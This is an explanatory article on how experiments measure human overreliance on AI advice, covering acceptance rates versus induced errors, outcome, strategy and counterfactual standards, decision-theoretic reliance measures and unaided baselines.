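# Choosing test cases so that following wrong AI advice counts as overreliance

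## When following a wrong AI answer is overreliance

Overreliance on artificial intelligence means relying on an AI system more than its abilities justify. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition, that a person overrelies by adopting a system's output when it is wrong or by delegating to the system when delegation is undesirable. The word refers to what people do, not to how much they trust the system. A programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole overrelies, and so does a doctor who follows a wrong AI diagnosis.

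In a typical experiment, participants judge a series of cases, such as whether two faces show the same person, whether a hotel review is fake, or whether a sentence contains a factual mistake. An AI system offers an answer to each one. Some of these answers are wrong, either because the system really makes that mistake or because the experimenter planted it. A trial with wrong advice is an error trial, and the acceptance rate is the share of error trials on which the participant's final answer matches the advice. This rate is easy to compute, and researchers often treat it as the measure of overreliance. For example, *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, an experiment with students who used ChatGPT, recorded "acceptance of incorrect AI advice" whenever a final answer matched an incorrect ChatGPT recommendation, and used this as its main behavioral sign of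 harmful reliance.

But people also make mistakes without AI advice. Suppose a participant calls two faces a match after the AI predicted a match, but the faces belong to different people. The participant may have been leaning towards "different" and switched after seeing the prediction, or might have called them a match anyway, because the faces look alike. The final answer is the same in both cases. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, call this a "fundamental ambiguity". The usual definition of overreliance does not remove it, since any adoption of a wrong output satisfies the definition.

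The acceptance rate leaves out the answer the person would have given alone. An error is induced if the person would have been right on that case without the AI. All other errors would have happened anyway. The expected number of these other errors depends on the case's no-aid accuracy, which is the share of people from the study population who answer it correctly without the AI.

That share can be low. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online raters check the factual accuracy of AI-generated sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. Without assistance, the raters were right on only 61.5% of the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong. The other 38.5% of their judgments counted as errors even though the raters had seen no AI advice (this includes cases where raters said they couldn't tell). On the sentences that the fact-checker got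 right, unassisted raters scored 71.3%. In these data, at least, the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong were harder for people too, so unaided errors were more common in the cases a researcher would use to look for overreliance.

### Advice with the case, or after a first answer

Whether an experimenter can tell induced errors from the rest depends largely on when the advice appears. In a concurrent procedure, the case and the advice come up on the screen together and the participant answers once. In a sequential procedure, the participant sees the case alone and gives a first answer, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer. (There are variants. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, also list advice that appears only on request and advice that appears after a delay.)

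Researchers borrowed the sequential procedure from the study of human advice, where it is called the judge-advisor system. The judge makes the decision and is responsible for it, while the advisor only recommends. It dates back at least to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995).

The concurrent procedure is closer to how people often use AI. Much software shows a recommendation before users have committed to an answer, and making people answer twice takes extra time. But the procedure records no first answer, so it doesn't show whether a person would have been right without the AI on a particular trial. Experimenters can still measure how often other people, or the same people on other cases, are right without it. Tejeda and colleagues built a statistical model that uses such unaided performance to estimate how often people switched to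 the AI's answer.

With the sequential procedure, the experimenter sees the switch directly but can't see what the same person would have done with the advice on screen from the start. Someone who has already worked through a case and committed to an answer may be less likely to change it. For this reason, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), whose measure in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* requires a first answer, concede that it only approximates real behavior. The AI may also influence the first answer. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, and noticed that repeated encounters with the AI could shift the answers people gave before they saw the advice on the next patient.

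It is unclear how much the timing matters. Tejeda and colleagues tested concurrent and sequential procedures on the same image-classification task, using three AI classifiers of increasing accuracy. Average human accuracy with AI help was 57%, 62% and 68% under the concurrent procedure and 56%, 61% and 65% under the sequential one, and they found no evidence of a difference. But these averages combine trials with right and wrong advice, so there could still be a difference on trials where the AI was wrong.

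Collecting a first answer helps only if the researcher uses it. The experiment with ChatGPT collected one, and its researchers coded revisions towards the advice separately, but their main indicator does not take the first answer into account. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, of which 20 collected a first answer and 4 showed the advice together with the task (some did both). The experiments differ in how they treat a trial on which the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all wrong. Ten follow an approach that scores this trial as overreliance, and another ten follow an approach that leaves it out of the count.

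### One hundred error trials

That choice can matter a lot. Suppose 100 people each face one error trial with two possible answers, "match" and "mismatch". On their own, 60 would answer correctly and 40 incorrectly.

With two options there is only one wrong answer, so the AI's wrong advice must be that answer. All 40 people who would be wrong alone therefore agree with the AI before they see its advice. Of the 60 who would be right alone, 15 switch to the wrong advice. If the 40 keep their answer, 40 + 15 = 55 people end up with the AI's wrong answer, an acceptance rate of 55%.

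Only 15 of those errors were induced. Harm was possible only on the 60 trials where the person's own answer was right, and it happened on 25% of them. People kept their right answers on the other 75%, a share that corresponds to what Schemmer and colleagues call relative self-reliance. In nearly three in four of the 55 acceptances, the person would have been wrong without the AI.

If the cases are easier, so that 90% of people get them right alone, and people's willingness to switch is still 25%, the acceptance rate drops to 32.5%. Of 100 people, 10 are wrong from the start, and a quarter of the other 90, or 22.5 on average, switch.

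Writing p for no-aid accuracy and s for the switching rate among people who would be right alone, the two-option case comes to:

acceptance rate = (1 − p) + p × s

induced errors, as a share of all error trials = p × s

The table keeps s at 25% and changes only the cases.

| No-aid accuracy | Wrong alone, per 100 | Induced errors, per 100 | Acceptance rate | Induced errors as a share of acceptances |
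|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5% | 20% |
| 60% | 40 | 15 | 55% | 27% |
| 90% | 10 | 22.5 | 32.5% | 69% |
| 100% | 0 | 25 | 25% | 100% |

The acceptance rate falls as the cases get easier, while the number of induced errors rises. In the 60% and 90% experiments, people who had the right answer gave it up equally often, and the 90% group lost more right answers in total. Yet comparing the acceptance rates would suggest that the 90% group resisted bad advice better. If nobody had switched in the 60% experiment, its acceptance rate would still have been 40%, which is higher than the 32.5% in the 90% experiment, where a quarter of the people who had the right answer switched.

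Holding s fixed is a simplification. Tejeda and colleagues found that people were more likely to take the AI's advice when they had low confidence in their own answer, so s would probably also fall on easier cases. The acceptance rate would then drop for two reasons, and nobody could tell from the rate alone how much each contributed.

More answer options reduce coincidental agreement with the AI, but the acceptance rate still overstates induced errors. Participants in the image-classification task chose among 16 categories. Suppose a share p of people would be right alone and the rest would spread evenly over the wrong answers. With L options, a share q = (1 − p)/(L − 1) then lands on the AI's wrong answer by coincidence. If everyone else switches to it at rate s, the acceptance rate is q + (1 − q) × s. For p = 60%, s = 25% and 16 options, that gives 27%. Of those 27 people in 100, about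 3 agreed by coincidence and 15 made induced errors. The remaining 9 followed the AI from one wrong answer to another, so they did not give up a right answer. Coincidental agreement could be higher if one wrong answer is especially tempting, because many people may choose it alone and the AI may well produce the same one.

Real two-option data behave much like the example. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had 86 people judge face pairs with the help of an AI whose predictions were right 92.5% of the time. In one block of trials the prediction appeared alongside the faces. In another, which the researchers call conditional, participants answered alone first, and the prediction appeared only if it contradicted them. On conditional trials with a wrong prediction, 25.58% of first answers already matched the AI's error. The remaining 74.42%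 were right, and of these people kept 83.85% after seeing the wrong advice. (When the AI's prediction was right, 89.38% of first answers were right too, so here again the AI's mistakes fell on cases that people found harder.)

Kokje and colleagues report significantly less overreliance in the conditional block, at 0.9% of all decisions against 2.12% with concurrent advice. The percentages are small because few predictions were wrong. As shares of the error trials alone, they are about 12% and 28%. The 12% covers only people who gave up a right answer, while the 28% also includes everyone who would have been wrong anyway, because the concurrent procedure offers no way to exclude them. The researchers note that when initial answers that already matched the wrong advice are included, the conditional figure rises to 2.82% of all decisions, or about 38% of error trials, which is higher than the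 concurrent figure.

If people in the concurrent block would also have been wrong alone about 26% of the time, then seeing the wrong advice immediately raised their error rate by less than 3 percentage points. In the conditional block, people abandoning right answers added 12 points. This comparison points the opposite way from the headline result, but it is a rough estimate because each block contained only three error trials per person, and the researchers warn that their wrong-advice comparisons may lack statistical power.

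### Why the cause of the error matters

Schemmer and colleagues give an ethical reason for separating the two sources of error. They see "a major difference" between an error made because the AI "convinced" the person to accept bad advice and one made because the person lacked the competence to solve the case alone. They describe a physician who misses a cancer after incorrect AI advice but would have diagnosed it unaided. The AI has made that patient worse off. If the physician would have missed the cancer anyway, the patient is no worse off than without the AI, and changing how the software displays its advice is unlikely to be the main remedy. Better training, a second reader, or a more accurate AI might help.

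The acceptance rate is useful when a hospital relies on doctors to catch its software's mistakes. The hospital needs to know how many mistakes the doctors accept, including those they would have made without the software, and 55% is the right number for that purpose. It is misleading to treat that number as a measure of the damage done by the advice, or to compare acceptance rates across experiments that used different cases.

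Even researchers who measure unaided performance differ in what they call overreliance. Jain and colleagues use the term only when people make more errors with the assistant than without it on items the AI got wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) makes the same comparison but treats a difference in gains as a sign of overreliance. One form of assistance raised accuracy by 17.4 points on items the AI got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on items it got wrong. This difference is not evidence that the assistance induced errors, because on the items the AI got wrong, people did no worse on average than they had done alone.

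An experimenter can't observe the same person seeing a case for the first time both with and without the AI. Von Felten and colleagues therefore conclude that assisted decisions need a baseline of uninfluenced human ones. Estimating induced errors from that baseline takes four steps. First, the experimenter measures unaided performance, either in a norming study, which establishes no-aid accuracy for each case beforehand, or in a no-aid condition, which is a group or block of trials without the AI within the experiment. Second, the experimenter uses those figures to choose error trials, because wrong advice can cause few additional errors on a case that almost everyone gets wrong alone. Third, the experimenter subtracts the error rate without the AI from the error rate with it on the same cases. The result is the excess error rate, which in the 100-trial example is 55% minus 40%, or 15 percentage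 points. Fourth, if participants gave an answer before seeing the advice, the experimenter sorts the error trials by whether that answer was right.

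## Choosing the standard by which reliance is judged

Estimating induced errors shows whether the advice made people worse off. A designer may instead want to know whether people catch the AI's mistakes, or whether they were sensible to follow its advice. Researchers use "overreliance" in all three senses, and each requires different test cases, so the designer has to pick a sense before choosing cases.

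The meanings can conflict on a single trial. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a hypothetical task on which a person has been right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure about a case and accepts the AI's answer, which turns out to be one of its rare mistakes. This is overreliance when judged by the outcome but not when judged by strategy, because the AI was far more likely to be right. If the standard is what the person would have done alone, it is overreliance only if they would have got this case right.

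### Judging by the outcome

The outcome-graded standard counts accepting wrong advice as overreliance and rejecting correct advice as underreliance. Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional view. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) still uses it, describing appropriate reliance as following AI recommendations when they are correct and disregarding them when they are not.

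The best argument for this standard is that it requires only the correct answer, the advice and the final answer, so experimenters can use it even when the advice appears together with the case. It also suits a hospital that relies on doctors to catch its software's mistakes.

Fok and Weld object that nobody can apply this standard until the result is known. A patient who sees the best doctor in the world and has an unlucky outcome did not choose badly. They also describe two loan applications with identical details and AI advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so by this standard accepting the advice was appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second, although nobody could have told the two applications apart. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) make a similar point in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that whether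 taking an umbrella is a good decision depends on the forecast and the inconvenience of carrying it or getting wet, not on whether it then rains.

These objections are strongest where the outcome depends partly on chance, as with loans. They are much weaker where a person could work out the right answer from what is on the screen, as with a sum, because accepting a visibly wrong answer can't be blamed on bad luck.

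The standard also doesn't account for how accurate people are without the AI. Fok and Weld imagine Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes with 80% and 50% accuracy on their own. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but both can always tell when it is right. Both accept its correct answers and solve the rest themselves, so their reliance is nearly perfect when graded by outcome, but Avery ends up 82% accurate and Blake 55%.

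For open-ended uses of language models, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance by whether users reach their goal. They would call users overreliant if they rely on the model and miss the goal, and underreliant if they don't rely on it, miss the goal, and would have reached it only by relying on it. Only the second definition depends on what would have happened otherwise, so a user who relies on the model but would have failed either way counts as overreliant.

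### Judging by strategy

Fok and Weld prefer a strategy-graded standard, under which people should accept advice when they can expect the AI to outperform them and reject it otherwise. Its main advantage is that it judges people by what they could know when they decided.

The choice of standard can change the verdict on the same experiment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%. They therefore accepted wrong advice on the remaining 15.3%, which is about 61% of the trials where the AI was wrong. Someone grading reliance by outcomes could call that serious overreliance and recommend more scepticism. But even if every override of wrong advice produced a right answer, participants were right on at most 63.9% of trials. They would have been right on 75% if they had always followed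 the AI, so on average they overrode it too often.

Deciding what information the expectation should use is difficult. Fok and Weld list several possibilities, including past performance, the details of the case, and the AI's recommendation itself. If only past performance counts, a person who accepts everything from a generally better AI never overrelies, even when they accept an obvious mistake. The standard is more demanding if the details of the case count too. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but can fail in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. A designer who adopts this standard has to say which details participants could reasonably have used. People may also misjudge their own accuracy relative to the AI's, so a policy that seems sensible can still lower performance.

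### Judging by what the person would have done alone

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) defines overreliance as trying to follow AI advice on a problem that the user "would solve more effectively on their own." Its taxonomy compares the advice with the answer the user would have reached alone. Following advice that is worse than that answer is overreliance, and rejecting advice that is better is underreliance. When the two are about equally good, it makes little difference whether the user follows the advice.

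This is the counterfactual standard, and the best case for it comes from the ethics of harm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) starts from the principle "first, do no harm" and the idea that an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it.

The main objection is that nobody can observe this comparison directly. Straitouri and colleagues study systems that narrow the options to a short list and require the expert to choose from it. To calculate harm exactly, they assume that shortening a list that still contains the right answer never turns a success into a failure. No experiment can check this, because it would have to observe the same decision with both the longer and the shorter list. An experiment can check a weaker assumption about average success,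 but that assumption gives only lower and upper bounds on the harm. Ordinary advice also differs from these systems because people can ignore it.

Applying the standard without measuring unaided performance can also give wrong results. In a reliance drill, an investigator secretly plants mistakes in the AI's output and flags users who miss them as potentially overreliant. Hunter and colleagues give the example of a question about which heart disorder causes wide splitting of the second heart sound. The right answer is atrial septal defect, but a language model they had instructed to mislead answered aortic stenosis. A medical student who didn't know the answer would probably miss the planted mistake and fail the drill, yet may not be overreliant by Hunter and colleagues' definition. In another example, they assume that doctors' unaided accuracy is high, so any medically important mistake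 makes the AI worse than the doctor. That is plausible for routine emails to patients, but experimenters should check it.

The table shows how the standards classify a person who accepts wrong advice. "AI expected to do better" is based on what the person could know about cases of this kind.

| Right alone on this case? | AI expected to do better? | By outcome | By strategy | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
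| Yes | Yes | Overreliance | Appropriate | Overreliance |
| Yes | No | Overreliance | Overreliance | Overreliance |
| No | Yes | Overreliance | Appropriate | Not overreliance |
| No | No | Overreliance | Overreliance | Not overreliance |

If reliance is judged by outcome, the designer can use any case with wrong advice and a settled correct answer. If it is judged by strategy, the designer needs a class of cases that participants can recognise, with right and wrong advice in known proportions. If it is judged by the counterfactual standard, the designer needs to know how accurate people are without the AI on the cases where its advice is wrong.

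### When deferring is reasonable

For a simple task, a short calculation shows when a person should defer to the AI. Suppose there are two possible answers, the AI is right on a share c of cases like this one, and the person is right on a share h. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person is no more or less likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong.

If the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. The AI is right and the person wrong with probability c(1 − h), and the reverse happens with probability (1 − c)h. So when they disagree:

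probability that the AI is right = c(1 − h) / [c(1 − h) + (1 − c)h]

This exceeds one half when c(1 − h) > (1 − c)h, which simplifies to c > h. So a person who knows nothing else about the case should side with whoever is more accurate.

If an AI is 90% accurate and a person is 80% accurate, they disagree on 260 of 1,000 cases. The AI is right on 180 of those, or 69%, so the person should defer when they disagree. If the person is 95% accurate, they disagree on 140 cases and the AI is right on only 45, or 32%, so the person should keep their own answer.

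The rule is a special case of an older result about voting. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 how to combine the votes of independent experts of known accuracy, as recounted in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013). Each vote is weighted by the logarithm of the expert's odds of being right. With only two experts, the heavier vote always wins, so *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) finds that the pair is exactly as accurate as its better member. Consulting the weaker expert adds nothing unless there is some sign of which cases they are good at.

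In the example with 80% human accuracy, someone who always defers to the AI is right on 900 cases instead of 800. But they would have been right alone on 80 of the 100 cases that the AI gets wrong. Those 80 are induced errors, even though always deferring is the best policy available to that person.

So if most people get a case right alone and many of them get it wrong after seeing the advice, the advice did harm on that case. That is not enough to call them unreasonable. A researcher who wants to say that must also show that h exceeds c on cases of this kind, or that participants could have detected the error. (Turning this rule into a cut-off for selecting cases is a separate step.)

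"Cases of this kind" has to include cases where the AI is right. The AI's accuracy on the error trials alone is zero, but participants don't know which trials those are. Suppose an experimenter takes a task on which people average 80% and the AI 90%, and picks error trials that 95% of people get right unaided. If those trials look like the others, participants have no reason to think they are more accurate than the AI on them. If the trials are visibly easy, or people feel much surer of their answers on them, the relevant comparison is between human and AI accuracy on visibly easy cases.

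A detectable error makes averages less important. Fok and Weld describe an AI that claims a maze has a way through and draws the path. A person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. Accepting a path that crosses a wall is careless however accurate the AI usually is. (The check works in one direction only, since a bad path doesn't prove that the maze has no solution.)

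The calculation also leaves out effort. It assumes that the person already has an answer, but often they are deciding whether to work one out. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) model that choice in *When Thinking Pays Off*. Someone who maximises their expected payoff accepts the AI's answer if c falls short of h by no more than the cost of effort divided by the sum of the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong. If the reward and penalty are £1 each and the effort of solving a case costs the person the equivalent of 12 pence, the threshold is 6 percentage points below h. A person who is 95% accurate should then accept advice from a 90% accurate AI.

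Holstein and colleagues still call this overreliance, but they attribute it to the incentives. In their experiment with 180 participants, they offered a bonus for correct independent answers only where the AI's confidence was low, which reduced overreliance and improved performance. Experimenters who pay a flat fee per case should therefore expect some people to accept advice even when they could have answered better themselves.

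### Correlated errors and unknown accuracy

People and AI often get the same cases wrong, as the fact-checking raters and the face matchers did. With two options, this correlation doesn't change the cut-off. Cases where both are right add equally to c and h, so the AI is right in more than half of the disagreements exactly when c exceeds h. The correlation does change the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, and it changes the harm a great deal. The table keeps the AI's accuracy at 90% and the person's at 80%, and varies how often both are wrong.

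| Both wrong, per 100 cases | AI right when they disagree | No-aid accuracy on the AI's errors | Right answers lost by always deferring, per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 100% | 10 |
| 2 (independent errors) | 69% | 80% | 8 |
| 5 | 75% | 50% | 5 |
| 8 | 86% | 20% | 2 |

Deferring is the better policy in every row, but it loses five times as many right answers in the top row as in the bottom one. A designer can therefore predict the number of induced errors only from people's unaided performance on the error trials, not from the overall accuracy of people and AI.

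With more than two options, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. The AI is still more likely than the person to be right exactly when c exceeds h, but its chance of being right may be below one half. The simple formula no longer works either. For a closely related calculation, *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) points out that one also needs to know how often the person and the AI choose the same wrong answer.

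Overlap matters in another way when people weigh the strength of evidence instead of choosing between two finished answers. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who may already have some of the evidence behind the AI's advice. A worker who treats all of that evidence as new counts the shared part twice. If the worker otherwise gives the AI full weight and more than half of the AI's evidence is shared, a more capable AI can make the worker less accurate. In that setting, people may use the advice poorly even when c is greater than h.

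Participants also have to know the accuracies, at least roughly. Someone with good reason to believe that an AI is 95% accurate is sensible to defer to it, even if the experimenter has planted so many errors that it is right only 60% of the time. An outcome-graded or counterfactual count would still be valid, but it would not show that the participant had used poor judgment.

Hullman and colleagues make this a general requirement. They argue that researchers can blame a loss on biased decisions only if the experiment gave participants the information a rational person would need to find the best decision. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flawed human behaviour, only 10 gave participants this information in at least one condition.

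Hullman and colleagues work through an imagined study of overreliance in which people decide whether to book flights that may be delayed. Participants learn that the AI is 80% accurate and see a confidence score for each prediction. Those who also see explanations follow wrong advice more often, so the imagined researchers conclude that explanations promote overreliance. Hullman and colleagues reject that conclusion. Participants are not told how often flights are delayed, and the confidence score does not take into account whether the AI predicted a delay, so even a perfectly rational participant could not work out the chance of a delay. A score that gave the probability that each particular prediction was right would solve the problem.

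Participants can also learn how accurate the AI is from labelled examples or from feedback after each trial, though Hullman and colleagues warn that they learn little from a single trial. To compare c with h, participants need some idea of their own accuracy too, which they could get from practice trials with feedback.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

A person can follow an AI about as often as they should and still do badly, by following it on the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates this problem from following the AI too often or too rarely. Its framework is a formal version of the strategy-graded standard, and it measures reliance over a whole set of trials instead of labelling each one.

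Measuring the reliance level requires the person's own answer, the AI's answer and the final decision. The level is the share of disagreements on which the person goes with the AI. It excludes trials on which the two already agree, because the person has nothing to choose between.

Guo and colleagues then compare people with an ideal decision-maker who can only choose between the person's answer and the AI's. The rational baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or never following it. The rational benchmark is the expected score of the ideal decision-maker, who knows how accurate the person and the AI each are given everything visible on a case, and always chooses the answer more likely to be right. The ideal decision-maker's reliance level is the appropriate one, and a higher level is overreliance.

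An invented example illustrates the losses. In 100 two-option cases, a participant and an AI agree on 80 and are right on 76 of those. They disagree on 12 blurry images, where the AI is right 9 times, and on 8 sharp images, where the participant is right 6 times. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI only on the blurry images, which is 12 of the 20 disagreements, a reliance level of 60%. The actual participant follows the AI on all 8 sharp images and 8 of the blurry ones, which is 16 of the 20, a reliance level of 80%.

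| Policy | Expected right answers |
|---|---|
| Never follow the AI | 85 |
| Always follow the AI (rational baseline) | 87 |
| Follow it on blurry images only (rational benchmark) | 91 |
| Best use of an 80% reliance level | 89 |
| The participant | 85 |

This participant loses 2 right answers by relying on the AI too often (91 − 89), which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The participant loses another 4 by relying on it in the wrong cases (89 − 85), which they call discrimination loss. They divide both by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, here also 4, which gives losses of 0.5 and 1. Telling this participant to trust the AI less would fix the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

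Guo and colleagues applied the framework to published experiments. In a 2019 study by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, with various kinds of AI help. The AI was so much better than the participants that always following it would have beaten their actual performance in every condition analysed. The rational benchmark was only slightly higher than the performance from always following the AI, so even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the design was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together. It would also be a poor basis for calling people unreasonable for accepting wrong advice, because accepting all the advice was close to the best they could do.

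Bansal and colleagues had avoided this problem in a 2021 experiment by using an AI about as accurate as their participants. One task used multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People with AI help did better than people alone or the AI alone, but adding the AI's explanations did not improve results further, and the researchers suspected that the explanations caused overreliance.

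Guo and colleagues found that participants in every condition relied on the AI more than was optimal, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to accept the advice on. If that is right, general warnings about the AI's fallibility would not have helped much, and participants needed better ways to tell which answers to doubt.

The size of the discrimination loss deserves some caution. When every case is different, as with text, researchers can't use the data to estimate how often the AI would be right on many cases like a given one. For their main results, Guo and colleagues let the ideal decision-maker learn from the same outcomes it was scored on, which makes it look better than any real person could be. They repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, and their conclusions held.

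Undertrust can also lower accuracy. Kong and colleagues, who relate their measure of trust to Guo and colleagues' reliance loss, analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with a language model's help. They estimated that these people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight they should have. Better-calibrated trust would have raised accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points with the stronger model, GPT-4o, and by almost nothing with the weaker one, Llama-3.1-8b.

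The appropriate reliance level also depends on which cases the experimenter includes. Guo and colleagues calculate it for a case drawn at random from the experiment. Adding trials where the AI is wrong and people do well alone lowers this level, even if people should rely on the same AI more in ordinary use. Researchers who plant many errors can therefore find overreliance in people whose habits would work well outside the laboratory.

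## Measuring how people do without the AI

To find out whether wrong advice caused an error, an experimenter has to estimate what people would have answered without the advice. The estimate can be the share of people who get one case right, a group's average accuracy over many cases, or one person's answer to one case. The four common ways to make this estimate don't all measure the same thing.

| Method | What it estimates | What it costs |
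|---|---|---|
| Norming study | Each case's average accuracy in the norming sample | A separate study before the main one |
| Randomised no-aid group, run at the same time | The group's average on the experiment's own cases | Participants who never see the advice |
| Unaided blocks or single probe trials | Each participant's average on comparable cases | Fewer aided trials per person |
| First answer on every trial | One person's answer to one case | Two answers per trial, and a different procedure |

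### Norming studies and randomised groups

Only a norming study produces results early enough to help choose the cases. For this reason, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) first tried out the 30 questions for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* on 90 undergraduates.

The norming figures are an unreliable baseline for measuring harm. Suppose 20% of the norming sample got a case wrong, and 35% of participants in the main experiment got it wrong after seeing bad advice. The advice may have caused the extra 15 points, but the main sample may also have been weaker, more tired or less well paid, and researchers can't separate these explanations using the data. Norming figures for the chosen cases also tend to be too extreme, because the cases were chosen partly on the basis of chance errors in those figures.

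Random assignment deals with both problems. If chance decides who sees the advice, the two groups differ only by chance in skill, motivation and everything else, measured or not. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) randomly assigned 3,793 adults from the UK and the US to four groups, one of which saw no AI advice. That group could serve as the baseline for all three AI groups, which keeps the cost down.

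The groups can still become less comparable after assignment. If a task is tedious without help, weaker participants may quit the no-aid group, which would make unaided performance look too good. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked adults in Argentina to solve a business problem with or without an AI assistant, and checked whether dropout differed between the groups. About a third of the eligible people dropped out, but completion was nearly equal, at 64% with the assistant and 66% without.

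A group working without the AI gives only an average error rate for each case. If 40% of that group gets a case wrong, about 40% of the people who saw the AI's advice would probably have gotten it wrong on their own too, but the experimenter can't tell which people those are.

### Using participants as their own baseline

Another option is to have the same people do some trials without the AI. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), each participant made at least three decisions without AI, three after talking to an ordinary chatbot and three after talking to a more sycophantic one, in random order. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in ability, so the experiment usually needs fewer participants.

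A person's unaided trials have to use different cases from their aided ones, so a difference between the two may only mean that one set of cases was harder. The usual solution is to rotate the cases, so that half of the participants see case A with advice and case B without it, and the other half see the reverse.

The order of the blocks also matters. If the unaided block always comes last, practice raises the baseline and makes the advice look more harmful than it was. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), people did a reaction task twice, once with a sham AI that they believed was active. Accuracy rose from 89.3% in the first round to 90.1% in the second. That practice effect is small, but harder tasks may leave more room for learning.

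Using an AI can also change how well people later do without it. Carnegie Mellon University describes a study in which people who asked an AI for direct answers did worse on problems afterwards, while people who asked only for hints did about as well as a control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed to begin with. Cruces and colleagues found no such loss when they took the assistant away. Less educated participants who had used it did 0.17 standard deviations better than the control group.

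The evidence is mixed on the direction of this carryover, so an experimenter can't simply correct for it. Collecting unaided answers before participants have used the AI is safer, as is having a random half start with the unaided block and analysing the first block separately. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), participants answered unaided questions before and after the aided ones, and the analysis adjusted the later scores for the earlier ones. Putting all unaided trials first has a smaller drawback, because participants have had practice by the time they reach the aided trials, which makes the harm from wrong advice look too small.

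Scattering single probe trials among the aided ones spreads practice more evenly. But by then participants are used to having help, and they may put less effort into the occasional trial without it. That would lower the baseline and make the harm from wrong advice look smaller.

Of the four methods, only asking for a first answer on every trial records what each person thought about each case. But von Felten and colleagues noticed that advice on earlier trials can influence first answers on later ones. Jones and colleagues avoided this by collecting answers to all 30 questions before anyone talked to the AI, then giving advice on five of them.

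A first answer is also a single observation. On a two-option question, someone who guesses will be right about half the time but might not give the same answer again. Asking people to answer first may change how they treat the advice, and *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested it as a way to reduce overreliance. If people normally see the advice straight away, the estimate of harm should come from a randomly assigned group that gets no AI advice, even if another part of the experiment collects first answers.

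### What has to match

The excess error rate is the difference between two groups' error rates, so anything that affects accuracy in only one group changes the result. A mismatch that makes the unaided participants too accurate will make the advice look more harmful than it was, while one that makes them too inaccurate will make it look less harmful, or even helpful.

Random assignment draws the people who work with and without AI from the same population, which a norming study or a borrowed baseline doesn't guarantee. Among participants without AI, Cruces and colleagues found that more educated people outscored less educated ones by 0.55 standard deviations. A baseline from university students could therefore be much too high for an experiment with the general public, and the difference would be wrongly attributed to the advice.

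People's unaided accuracy must also be measured on the same cases, not just on the task as a whole, because the cases that the AI gets wrong are often harder for people too. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking data, the harm from wrong advice would have been overstated by about 10 points if the baseline had been unaided accuracy on the sentences that the AI got right. Clinical studies have a similar problem if doctors read one set of cases with the AI and another set without it.

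Time is harder to match because using an AI takes time. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the chatbot conversations lasted 2.5 to 4 minutes, while participants in the control condition went straight to their final decision. Extra time with a problem can help people notice a mistake, so this design may understate the harm done by wrong advice. To avoid this, a control group could spend the same time rereading the case. If total time is fixed, the study can instead overstate the harm, because reading the advice takes time away from the case. Whether to count errors caused by that lost time as harm from the advice depends on whether real users would be under the same time pressure.

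Instructions here include payment, practice, feedback and any extra questions. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) gave participants with and without AI predictions the same eight practice trials and told all of them after each trial whether they had been right. If only the unaided group had received this feedback, that group could have learned the task faster, making the AI look worse.

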